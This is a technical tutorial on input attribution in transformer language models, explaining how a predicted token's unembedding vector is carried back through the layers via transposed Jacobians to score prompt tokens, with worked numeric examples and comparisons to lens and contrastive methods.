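# Carrying a token's unembedding vector back through a transformer to score its input tokens

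## The question, and the parts of a transformer it involves

Given a text, a language model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary as a possible next token. Input attribution is the attempt to find which parts of the text a given score depended on. One method takes the vector that represents the predicted token at the model's output, carries it backwards through the network to the input, and compares it with the tokens of the prompt. This method has no settled name, and versions of it appear in work on saliency maps and in more recent work on "lenses".

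Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, begin with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues with "barking". Asked which of the six words produced that continuation, most readers would name "dog", since dogs bark. "From" is also a plausible answer, because the verb after it has to end in -ing. Yin and Neubig found that the usual gradient-based scores tend to favour the word just before the prediction, which here is "from". That word rules out "bark" and "barked", but it doesn't explain why the model scored "barking" above "crying" or "walking". We therefore need to specify which output quantity the input words are meant to explain. The simplest choice, and the one to start with, is the model's raw score for "barking".

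A direct way to measure how much each input word matters is to blank it out, run the model again and see how far the score drops. Yin and Neubig treat gradient methods as an approximation to this measurement that avoids a new run for every deletion. Both approaches show which inputs matter for a prediction but not necessarily how the model uses them, a limit of input attribution that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. A high score for "dog" would be equally consistent with the model drawing on something like knowledge about dogs and with it completing a stock phrase.

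### From words to a logit

GPT-2 is a transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly common words and pieces of rarer ones. Each token then gets an input embedding, the vector that stands for it when it enters the first layer. A 2020 post by a writer who goes by nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*, gives the sizes for a GPT-2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters: a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and vectors of 1,600 numbers. If every word of the dog prompt counts as one token, the model starts from six such vectors, x₁ for "Can" up to x₆ for "from". (GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes each token's position, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

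From then on the model keeps one vector at each position, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the residual stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers pass their results to one another through it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it takes something from the vector at one token and adds it to the vector at another, with weights that the model works out afresh for each prompt. The feed-forward part then applies the same nonlinear transformation at each position separately. For one position, a whole layer amounts to

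new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

The final vector at a position is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. This GPT-2 has 48 layers and each makes two additions, 96 in all.

In models of this type, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. So in the example, the vector that yields "barking" began as the embedding of "from", and anything "dog" contributed to it had to come through attention, perhaps via several other positions and layers.

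Two steps remain. A final normalisation brings the last position's vector to a standard size; call the result y. The unembedding matrix W then turns y into scores. It has one row for each vocabulary token, and that row, w, is the token's unembedding vector. The token's score is the dot product of the two:

z = w · y

The model computes the token's logit, z, by multiplying each entry of w by the corresponding entry of y and adding up the products. The logit is high when y is large in the direction of w. The softmax then converts the 50,257 logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

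### Gradients and Jacobians

A derivative measures how fast one number changes as another changes. When a number depends on several others, its gradient is the list of its derivatives with respect to each of them. For example, if z = a × b, with a = 2 and b = 3, raising a by 0.01 raises z by 0.03, and raising b by 0.01 raises z by 0.02, so the gradient is (3, 2). At a = 2 and b = 5, the gradient would be (5, 2), because the effect of changing a depends on the value of b. Similarly, in a transformer, the effect of a small change to one token's embedding depends on the other tokens in the prompt.

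A Jacobian extends this to functions whose output is also a vector. It is a matrix with one row per output number and one column per input number, and each entry is the derivative of its row's output with respect to its column's input. If the function above returned both a × b and a + b, its Jacobian at (2, 3) would have rows (3, 2) and (1, 1). Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the input gives approximately the resulting change in the output.

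Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, apply this to a language model by treating y as a function of all the input embeddings. For each input position t they define the Jacobian Jₜ = ∂y/∂xₜ, which records how y responds to small changes in the embedding at that position. In the GPT-2 above it would be a 1,600-by-1,600 matrix, about 2.6 million numbers for every token of the prompt. Almost none of that detail is needed, because the question concerns a single logit. Suppose the embedding at position t changes by a small amount Δxₜ. Then

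Δy ≈ Jₜ Δxₜ

Δz = w · Δy ≈ w · (Jₜ Δxₜ) = (Jₜᵀ w) · Δxₜ

where Jₜᵀ is Jₜ with its rows and columns exchanged. The last expression has moved the matrix from the embedding's side of the dot product to the side of w. What stands there now, Jₜᵀ w, is a vector of 1,600 numbers that one can compare directly with anything at the input. It is the target vector for position t: the unembedding vector of "barking", carried back to that position on this prompt. It is also exactly the gradient of the logit with respect to xₜ. Of all small changes of a given size to the embedding, the one that points along the target vector raises the logit most. Software can compute the target vectors for all six positions in one backward pass, without building any of the Jacobians.

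The ≈ signs matter because these gradient estimates are local. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a Jacobian describes a function only near the point where it is computed. Replacing "dog" with "cat", or deleting "dog", is a jump from one embedding to another that may well land outside that region, so the gradient's prediction of the effect may be wrong.

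### Why not compare the two vectors directly?

The unembedding vector w and the embedding x₅ of "dog" both have 1,600 entries, so we could take their dot product directly. The problem is that w belongs to the output and x₅ to the input, and the layers in between change the coordinates.

For example, suppose a model works with vectors of two numbers, and its layers rotate every vector 90 degrees counterclockwise. A token's embedding of (1, 0) then becomes (0, 1) at the output. If the predicted word's unembedding vector is (0, 1), its logit is 1, and the input token is wholly responsible for it. But the dot product of the unembedding vector with the token's original embedding is 0, which wrongly suggests that the token contributed nothing. Carrying the unembedding vector back through the layers reverses the rotation and gives (1, 0), whose dot product with the embedding is 1, which matches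 the logit.

Elhage and colleagues analyse a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding matrix. Nothing moves information between positions, so the model can only predict the next token from the present one, and the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Full-sized transformers also contain this direct path, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that it often helps with pairs like "Barack" and "Obama" that no general rule of grammar covers. They add that the unembedding matrix should not be expected to invert the embedding. Comparing "barking" directly with "dog" would therefore reflect at most how readily "barking" comes immediately after "dog", which doesn't matter in a prompt where "from" stands between them. GPT-2 is slightly different because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The figures in *interpreting GPT*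 indicate that decoding one of its embeddings directly returns something close to the input token itself, so the comparison would mostly test whether a prompt token is the same as the predicted one.

Skipping the layers is still useful for inspecting a model's intermediate states. The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, applies the final normalisation and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing. Nostalgebraist introduced it in that 2020 post, after finding that decoding GPT-2's intermediate states this way often produced sensible guesses at the next token well before the last layer.

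*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) expresses the shortcut as a formula in which every later layer adds zero to the residual stream. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes the same assumption as treating those layers as the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. The Jacobian of the skipped layers is then the identity matrix, so w travels back unchanged. This is a problem for attribution when the assumption is applied all the way down to the embeddings, because the skipped layers would move no information between positions. Under this assumption, "dog" could not influence the word after "from".

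Nostalgebraist observes that a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer, in which case the logit lens would return nonsense. Two features of transformers and their training probably discourage such rotation. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates the same unless there is some reason to change them. The usual penalty on large weights during training also favours many small changes over a few large ones.

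Still, the coordinates do change from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues compared the statistics of the residual stream at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They found that layers farther apart had less similar statistics, even after they removed two outlying dimensions that dominated the comparison. The statistics often changed sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the unembedding matrix uses. The documentation of their software, *Tuned Lens*, lists rotation, shifting and stretching among the changes that can occur between layers. A vector carried from the output back to the embeddings has to cross every layer where such changes can occur.

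### Two meanings of "per-token target"

Calling the result of carrying w back a "target for each token" would be ambiguous. The phrase fits two different objects, which are easy to confuse because both come from multiplying an unembedding vector by a Jacobian.

So far, "tokens" has meant the tokens of the prompt. For a chosen output word, each input position gets its own target vector. The dog prompt has six target vectors for "barking" and another six for "crying". Adding a word to the prompt may change all of them, since each Jacobian depends on everything the model has read. Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, a text written like instructions to a chatbot, and scored each input token by the length of its target vector. The highest-scoring token was "deceive" for the output word "truthful" and "argue" for "nice".

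In the other sense, the tokens are those in the vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) average the Jacobian from a given layer to the last one across a thousand prompts and many pairs of positions within each prompt. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by this average produces one lens vector per vocabulary token at that layer. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses these vectors to read intermediate states. A model with GPT-2's vocabulary would have 50,257 lens vectors at each layer, and they would be the same for every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average to isolate the model's general disposition to produce a word. They argue that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes this disposition with the particular way the model is using a concept in that context.

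The question of which words led to "barking" on this occasion is about a particular use, so we should compute the target vectors. Lens vectors take less computation to apply once they have been estimated, but they rely on an average Jacobian, which, as Ostrow and colleagues note, need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. If a certain change to a vector raises the logit of "barking" by 1 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the logit on every prompt.

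## Carrying the vector back, step by step

Write gₜ for the target vector at position t, so that gₜ = Jₜᵀ w. The Jacobian Jₜ describes the combined effect of all the layers, so there is no simple formula for it. But each layer consists of a few operations whose own Jacobians are easy to write down, and the chain rule combines them. If one operation has Jacobian A and the next has Jacobian B, the two together have Jacobian BA. Transposing a product reverses its order:

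(BA)ᵀ w = Aᵀ (Bᵀ w)

We can therefore carry w back through the later operation, then carry the result back through the earlier one, without multiplying two matrices together. With vectors of 1,600 numbers, multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about 2.6 million multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for multiplying two matrices.

Call the vector at any intermediate stage the carried vector, c. It is always the gradient of the logit with respect to the model's state at that stage. At the output this is immediate, since z = w · y has gradient w. Now suppose that c is the gradient with respect to the output of some operation with Jacobian B. A small change Δ in the operation's input changes its output by BΔ, and therefore changes the logit by

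c · (BΔ) = (Bᵀc) · Δ

So Bᵀc is the gradient with respect to the operation's input. Repeating this step down to the embeddings gives the exact gradient gₜ = ∂z/∂xₜ.

Backpropagation uses the same procedure during training. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), a study of the information in training gradients, compares the carried vector to a hidden state of the backward pass. Its backward pass starts from the training loss, which depends on every logit, so the starting vector is a weighted sum of all the unembedding vectors. The correct token's weight is p − 1, where p is its probability, and every other token's weight is its own probability. Carrying a vector back is linear, so the loss gradient at each input position is a sum of the target vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary, with the same weights. If "barking" is the correct token and the model gives it a probability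 of 0.99, all the weights are small and the loss gradient may be close to zero, even though the target vector for "barking" can still be long.

### The final normalisation and the residual stream

The first operation on the way back is the final normalisation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Both then rescale each entry by a learned factor, which we can ignore here.

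RMSNorm is the simpler case. Let h be the state that enters it, r the root mean square of h, and d the number of entries, so that y = h/r. Differentiating gives

c = (w − (z/d) y) / r

We divide by r because a given change has less effect when the state is large. The subtraction removes the part of w that points along h. Making h 1% longer doesn't change y, so the gradient can't have a component in that direction.

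For example, let h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0). Then r is about 3.54, the logit is 0.849, and the carried vector is (0.181, −0.136). The second entry is negative even though w has a zero there, because raising the 4 increases r, which shrinks the normalised first entry, the only one that contributes to the logit. LayerNorm has the same effect, and it also subtracts the carried vector's mean from each of its entries.

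This step also makes target vectors slightly different from the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines its Jacobian up to the last residual stream, before the final normalisation, so its lens vectors leave out this step. Modern transformers also normalise the input to each attention and feed-forward part, and the same rule applies there.

Next come the layers, where each part adds some function f of the residual stream to it:

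new h = h + f(h)

If f has Jacobian B, a small change Δ in h changes the sum h + f(h) by Δ + BΔ, so the carried vector c becomes c + Bᵀc. One copy of c goes back along the residual stream unchanged, another goes back through f, and the two results are added. Katz and colleagues note that the starting vector therefore skips to earlier layers and enters the gradient of every feed-forward layer.

The GPT-2 above has 96 additions, so its full Jacobian is a product of 96 factors of the form (identity + B). Multiplying out the brackets would give 2⁹⁶ terms, about 8 × 10²⁸, one for each choice of which parts to pass through and which to skip. Ferrando and colleagues write out the forward version for a simplified model with two attention layers, which has four terms: one path that skips both layers, one through each layer alone, and one through both. A backward pass computes the sum of all the terms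 without listing them, but we can't tell from the sum alone which paths it came from. A target vector for "dog" may combine a large positive contribution from one path with a large negative contribution from another.

### The feed-forward part

The feed-forward part contains a large number of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries, or 6,400 per layer in this GPT-2. Neuron m takes the dot product of the state h with its input weights uₘ, applies a nonlinear function φ, and adds that multiple of its output weights vₘ to the residual stream:

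f(h) = Σₘ φ(uₘ · h) vₘ

On the way back the input and output weights swap roles:

Bᵀc = Σₘ (vₘ · c) φ′(uₘ · h) uₘ

The first factor measures how much the neuron's output vector would raise the logit. The second, φ′, is the slope of the nonlinear function at the neuron's current input. Multiplying the neuron's input weights by both factors gives the vector that is carried back through the neuron.

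Suppose a neuron has input weights (1, 2) and output weights (3, 0), and let φ leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Let c = (1, 0), so its dot product with the output weights is 3. If h = (1, 1), the neuron's input is 3, the slope is 1, and the neuron passes back 1 × 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6). If h = (−1, 0), the input is −1, the slope is 0, and the neuron passes back nothing. The carried vector therefore depends on which neurons the prompt activates, which is one reason the same w leads to different target vectors on different prompts.

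### Attention

The steps so far all happen at a single position. The carried vector starts at the last position, which is "from" in the dog prompt, and only attention can move it to other positions.

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. For one head and one attending position, Ferrando and colleagues write the output in a form equivalent to

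output = Σⱼ aⱼ M hⱼ

where hⱼ is the state at position j, aⱼ is the attention weight on that position, and M is a fixed matrix that determines what the head takes from a state and how it writes this to the residual stream. The weights come from a softmax over scores sⱼ. Each score is a dot product between a query, which the head computes from the attending position, and a key, which it computes from position j.

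The state at position j therefore affects the output through the content that the head moves and through the attention weights, which it helps to set. The carried vector has a separate path back through each.

The value path concerns the content. With the weights held constant, a change Δ in hⱼ changes the output by aⱼ M Δ, so position j receives

aⱼ Mᵀ c

A position with an attention weight of 0.75 gets three times as much along this path as one with a weight of 0.25.

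For the attention path, we need to know what the logit would gain from a shift in the weights. Let bⱼ = c · M hⱼ, which is the first-order effect on the logit of each unit of weight on position j, and let b̄ = Σⱼ aⱼ bⱼ be the average over all positions at the present weights. Because the weights always add up to 1, raising one score takes weight away from the other positions. The softmax derivative takes account of this:

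∂z/∂sⱼ = aⱼ (bⱼ − b̄)

So a higher score for position j raises the logit if that position's content contributes more to the logit than the current mixture does, and lowers it if it contributes less. The derivatives of the logit with respect to the scores sum to zero over the positions. We then multiply each one by the derivative of its score, which is a dot product of a query and a key. Position j therefore receives a multiple of the query, carried back through the matrix that produces keys, and the attending position receives a combination of the keys, carried back through the matrix that produces queries.

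*FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced a fast, memory-efficient attention algorithm, derives these formulas by hand. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a version for very low-precision arithmetic, uses the same formulas in its backward pass.

The attention path vanishes in some cases where attention clearly matters. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, b̄ is almost equal to that position's bⱼ, and the weights on all the others are near zero, so every derivative above is close to zero. The head may have made a choice that the whole prediction depends on, but no small change in the scores would alter it. "Dog" would then receive the carried vector through the value path alone. (A later section covers methods that drop the attention path deliberately by treating the weights as constants.)

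Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the carried vector can only stay where it is or move to earlier positions. In the dog prompt, the last layer's attention sends it from "from" to all six positions. In the layer below, each of those positions sends its vector to itself and the positions before it, so "dog" can only receive contributions from "dog" and "from", while "Can" receives them from all six.

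An experiment by Katz and colleagues shows this spreading indirectly. A layer's weight gradient is a sum with one term per position, so its rank (the number of independent directions it contains) can't exceed the number of positions with a non-zero carried vector. The researchers ran one backward pass for each of 100 prompts through several GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, and measured the rank at each feed-forward layer. In the last layer the rank was 1, because the backward pass reaches that feed-forward part before crossing any attention, when only the final position has a carried vector. In all the other layers, the rank equalled the number of tokens in the prompt in over 98.5% of cases. So below the last layer, practically every position has a carried vector, and nearly all of these vectors point in independent directions.

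### A worked example with two tokens

We can see how the paths combine in a model small enough to compute by hand. It has two tokens, two-dimensional vectors, one attention head, and no normalisation or feed-forward layers. The embeddings are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). The matrix M doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second unchanged, so M x₁ = (2, 0) and M x₂ = (0, 1).

The second position attends to both tokens. Its scores are k · x₁ and k · x₂ with k = (ln 3, 0), which stands for the query after it has gone through the key matrix. For now, hold k fixed. The scores are ln 3 and 0, and their exponentials are 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The final state is

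y = x₂ + 0.75 M x₁ + 0.25 M x₂ = (0, 1) + (1.5, 0) + (0, 0.25) = (1.5, 1.25)

With w = (1, 0), the logit is 1.5.

The residual stream copies w back to the second position, which receives (1, 0). Multiplying w by Mᵀ gives (2, 0), and the value path passes 0.75 of this, (1.5, 0), to the first position and 0.25, (0.5, 0), to the second. Without the attention path, both tokens would have the same target vector, (1.5, 0).

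For the attention path, b₁ = w · M x₁ = 2 and b₂ = w · M x₂ = 0, and their weighted average is 1.5. The derivatives with respect to the scores are 0.75 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.375 and 0.25 × (0 − 1.5) = −0.375. Multiplying these by k gives (0.412, 0) and (−0.412, 0).

| Contribution | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual copy | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Value path | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Attention path | (0.412, 0) | (−0.412, 0) |
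| Target vector | (1.912, 0) | (1.088, 0) |

The signs in the attention row make sense. Raising the first entry of x₁ draws attention towards the first token, whose content raises the logit. Raising the first entry of x₂ shifts attention from the first token to the second, whose content adds nothing to the logit.

We can check the result by changing an embedding and running the model again. If x₁ becomes (1.01, 0), the logit rises by 0.01915, and the target vector predicts 0.01912. The value path alone predicts 0.015. The estimate is much worse for a large change. Setting x₁ to (0, 0) lowers the logit from 1.5 to 0, while the target vector predicts a fall of 1.912.

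In a real transformer, the query would also depend on x₂. Suppose the model computes k by multiplying the second entry of x₂ by (ln 3, 0), which gives the same k as before. Raising that entry makes the second position attend more strongly to the first token. This dependence adds (0, 0.412) to the second token's target vector, which becomes (1.088, 0.412). The attending position's own embedding can therefore affect the logit by changing the attention weights, even if none of its content reaches the logit.

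### Why the transpose and not the inverse

Carrying a vector back means multiplying it by the transpose of the Jacobian. Multiplying by the inverse would instead undo the layers, giving the input that would produce w at the output. The сtranspose and inverse differ for most matrices, but they are the same for a rotation, so Section 1's example of a model that rotates its vectors by 90 degrees doesn't show the difference.

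In the two-token model, the Jacobian of the final state with respect to x₁ has rows (1.912, 0) and (−0.206, 0.75). The −0.206 comes from attention, because raising the first entry of x₁ takes weight away from the second token, which lowers the second entry of the final state. Multiplying w by the transpose gives (1.912, 0), as before. Multiplying it by the inverse gives (0.523, 0.144).

To first order, (0.523, 0.144) is the change in x₁ that would move the final state by exactly (1, 0). The 0.144 cancels the side effect on the final state's second entry, but the logit doesn't depend on that entry, so we don't need to cancel it. The smallest change in x₁ that raises the logit by 1 is, to first order, (0.523, 0), which points in the same direction as the target vector. The inverse constrains every entry of the final state, 1,600 of them in GPT-2, when we only need to constrain the logit, a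 single number.

The transpose gives the direction of fastest increase because, among changes Δ of a given length ε, the dot product gₜ · Δ is largest when Δ points along gₜ. Its value is then ε times the length of gₜ. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for any output direction and use it to justify their scores. In the example, moving x₁ by 0.01 along (1, 0) raises the logit by about 0.019, and moving it the same distance along (0, 1) has no effect.

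The inverse can even point towards changes that barely affect the logit. Consider a Jacobian that multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and let w = (1, 1). The transpose gives (10, 0.1), which points mostly along the entry that affects the output most. The inverse gives (0.1, 10), because the second entry has to change by 10 to change the output by 1. A step of length 0.01 along (10, 0.1) raises the logit by 0.1, while a step of the same length along (0.1, 10) raises it by 0.002.

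Target propagation, a training method, does use inverses. It gives each layer a target state, found by running a slightly improved output back through approximate inverses of the layers. *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation* (Meulemans, Carzaniga and colleagues, 2020) shows that in an invertible network, and for small steps, the signal sent back differs from backpropagation's only in using the inverse Jacobian instead of the transposed one. This makes sense for training, where the goal is to find what a layer should have produced. In attribution, we take the layer's state as given and want to know what the logit depended on.

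Meulemans and colleagues also describe a family of methods in between, with a damping constant λ:

Jᵀ (J Jᵀ + λI)⁻¹ w

where I is the identity matrix. As λ goes to zero this approaches the inverse, or the nearest substitute if J has no inverse. When λ is very large it is nearly proportional to the transpose. For the Jacobian with entries 10 and 0.1, setting λ to 1 gives (0.099, 0.099), which treats the sensitive and the insensitive direction alike.

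Every matrix has a transpose, but a transformer would in any case rarely have an inverse to use. Meulemans and colleagues note that deep networks are not generally invertible, because layers differ in size and some nonlinear functions discard information. In *Trust Your Targets*, Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson (2026) list strictly invertible layers and infinitesimal steps among the assumptions behind earlier theory of target propagation, and describe both as damaging in practice. A transformer's final LayerNorm alone breaks the first assumption. Adding the same constant to every entry of its input leaves its output unchanged, so no inverse can recover the original input from the output.

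### Computing the vectors on one prompt

Nobody has to program these rules by hand. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the standard method for carrying a vector back through a function with many outputs, which is to take the dot product of the outputs with the vector and use software to compute the gradient of the resulting number, in this case the logit.

```
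x = embeddings(prompt)              # n vectors, one per token
y = layers_and_final_norm(x)[n]     # final state at the last position
z = dot(W[target], y)               # logit of the chosen token
g = gradient(z, x)                  # n vectors; g[t] belongs to token t
```

The last line is the backward pass. One pass is enough for all the positions because they share the computation above them. The vector starts at "from", and only attention splits it between positions. A second output word requires a new starting vector and another backward pass, but not another forward pass.

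Liu and colleagues' published code, *JacobianScopes*, adds an array of zeros to the input embeddings and takes the gradient with respect to that array. The zeros don't change the forward pass, and the gradient is the same as it would be with respect to the embeddings. The gradient should be taken with respect to the vectors at each position, not the model's embedding table. A word that occurs twice in the prompt has only one row in the table, so the gradient for that row would be the sum of the word's two target vectors. In GPT-2 the table is also the unembedding matrix, so the gradient would include a further term from the output. By default, the code leaves out the first two positions of the prompt.

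Liu and colleagues timed a short translation prompt on an NVIDIA RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027, so the two together took about 1.4 times as long as the forward pass alone. They say the backward pass adds little time because they switch off the gradients for the model's parameters, which training needs but attribution doesn't. This is a single measurement, and the ratio will vary with hardware and prompt length.

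General estimates are higher. According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), computing a function and carrying one vector back through it takes at most four times as many operations as computing the function alone. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the factor below six and typically at two or three, while according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* it is often four or five. These factors are all small and don't depend on the number of inputs.

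Computing the full Jacobian takes longer because it needs one backward pass for each entry of the final state. With 1,600 entries and 0.027 seconds per pass, that takes about 43 seconds for one prompt, although running several passes in parallel would shorten it.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. The backward pass needs values from the forward pass, including the neurons' slopes and the attention weights, and in the worst case the storage grows with the number of operations. The attention weights are the most awkward to store because each head has one for every pair of positions, or about a million for a prompt of 1,000 tokens (roughly half are zero because tokens can't attend to later ones). *FlashAttention* recomputes them in small blocks during the backward pass instead of storing them. It computes the average b̄ as the dot product of the carried vector with the head's output,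 which is already available. In the two-token example, the head's output is (1.5, 0.25), and its dot product with w is 1.5, the correct value of b̄. With this method, the extra memory grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than its square.

Low-precision arithmetic can spoil the result without any error message, because a carried vector may contain numbers too small for the format to represent. In a diagnostic on one failing checkpoint, *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* reports that the 8-bit format E4M3 rounded to zero about 97% of the gradient values arriving at the attention outputs. Another 8-bit format, E5M2, reduced this to about 14% because it covers a wider range of sizes, though at lower accuracy. Those were training gradients, which become small when the model is confident, so a backward pass that starts from w may lose fewer values. But a target vector rounded to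 zero would look the same as one for a token with no influence, so it's worth repeating the calculation at higher precision before concluding that a token didn't matter.

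## Choosing the output direction and the scoring rule

We can carry back any vector v with as many entries as the final state y, not just an unembedding vector. The result, Jₜᵀv, is the gradient of v · y, so our choice of v determines what the scores explain. We also have to choose how to turn the vector at each position into a single number. Either choice can change which input token scores highest.

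### Why this word and not that one

Starting with w explains the logit of "barking". A logit means little by itself, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If "from" raised all 50,257 logits by 1, it would get credit for "barking" without making that word more likely. It is more likely that "from" raises the logits of all the -ing words together.

Yin and Neubig avoid this by explaining the difference between the logits of two words, the target and an alternative that they call the foil. The starting vector is

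v = w_target − w_foil

and the quantity it explains is z_target − z_foil, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Because carrying a vector back is linear, the contrastive target vector at each position is the target vector for "barking" minus the one for "crying". Where a token supports both words equally, the two cancel. In Yin and Neubig's GPT-2 example, the contrast with "crying" picked out "dog", and the contrast with "walking" picked out "stop", presumably because people want to stop barking more often than walking.

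A contrast can also reveal evidence against the target. In the two-token model from the last section, let the foil's unembedding vector be (0, 1), which gives the foil a logit of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the target. The contrastive target vectors are (2.118, −0.75) and (0.882, −1.25), and their dot products with the embeddings are 2.118 and −1.25. The second token therefore favours the foil, although its dot product for the target alone is 0. Setting its embedding to zero confirms this by widening the gap between the logits from 0.25 to 1.5.

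Yin and Neubig tested the idea on sentences where grammar determines which words are evidence for the prediction. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They took 12 sets of such sentence pairs and wrote rules to mark the decisive words. For both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar open model, contrastive scores generally agreed with the marked words better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. This is encouraging, but the rules mark the words a grammarian would use, and a model could get the right answer from something else.

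They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, and contrastive explanations helped only a little. Across 4,000 guesses, the students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. On the half of the examples where GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, the figures were close to chance, at 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.3%.

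Contrastive scores depend on the foil, and a prompt may have many plausible foils. Yin and Neubig used this dependence to study what evidence a model needs for different decisions. For each target in a set of common words, they computed contrastive scores against each of 10,000 foils over 500 sentences, then grouped the foils with similar scores. When the target was "he", one group consisted of feminine pronouns, whereas the nearest neighbours of "she" in GPT-2's embedding space were more mixed and included "they", "we" and "it".

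### Logits or probabilities

Instead of picking a foil, we could explain the logarithm of the target's probability p. Its gradient with respect to y is

v = w − Σₖ pₖ wₖ

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the training-loss gradient from the last section with its sign reversed, and it amounts to a contrast between the target and the model's average candidate. If the two words above were the entire vocabulary, the target would have a probability of 0.562, and v would be 0.438 times the contrastive direction. The scores would shrink from 2.118 and −1.25 to 0.927 and −0.547, in the same ratio.

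Log-probabilities are convenient when the answer is longer than one token, because the log-probabilities of its tokens sum to that of the whole answer. In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) computed gradient times input for every answer option in 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using each option's total log-probability as the quantity to explain. They did this for 239 open models and used the resulting patterns of scores to compare the models.

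Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start from the unembedding vector and score the logit rather than the probability, partly because the gradient of a confident prediction vanishes. They acknowledge that this misses some parts of a model that work by suppressing competing words, which raises the target's probability but not its logit. Contrasting the target with the suppressed word would catch these parts, but only if we thought to use that word as the foil.

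### Directions for the whole distribution

Liu and colleagues build a general framework around the choice of v and define three scores, which they call Jacobian Scopes. Each score is the length of the carried-back vector, written ‖ ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Name | Starting vector | Score at position t | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | w, the target's unembedding vector | ‖Jₜᵀ w‖ | Which input tokens could most affect this word's logit? |
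| Fisher Scope | u₁, the direction in which a small change to y most alters the distribution | ‖Jₜᵀ u₁‖ | Which could most affect the distribution over all words? |
| Temperature Scope | ŷ = y / ‖y‖, the direction of the final state | ‖Jₜᵀ ŷ‖ | Which could most affect the model's confidence? |

The Semantic Scope is the length of the target vector. In one demonstration on LLaMA-3.2 1B, the token "Columbia" most influenced the prediction "liberal", and the pair "the South" most influenced "conservative".

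The Fisher Scope needs a measure of how much the whole distribution changes. Liu and colleagues use the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since zero is its minimum, its gradient at the original prompt is zero, and a first-order score would be zero for every token. The leading effect of a small change Δy is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ Δyᵀ F Δy

F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) W

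Here p is the list of all the predicted probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. The formula for F is less opaque than it looks. It equals

F = Σₖ pₖ (wₖ − w̄)(wₖ − w̄)ᵀ, with w̄ = Σₖ pₖ wₖ

which is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when each counts in proportion to its word's probability. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, u₁, is therefore the direction along which the likely candidates differ most. If only two words have any appreciable probability, u₁ points along the difference between their unembedding vectors, and the Fisher Scope becomes a contrastive score that has found its own foil. It also survives confident predictions. F shrinks as one word takes nearly all the probability, but u₁ always has length 1.

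We can compute F from the logits, so the Fisher Scope still takes only one backward pass. But it uses only u₁, which accounted for about 37% of the sum of F's eigenvalues on average across 1,000 passages. The top ten eigenvectors accounted for about 65%, though using more than one barely improved the results of deletion tests, which a later section covers. The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, so we can use the length of the carried-back vector but can't read a positive or negative dot product as support or opposition.

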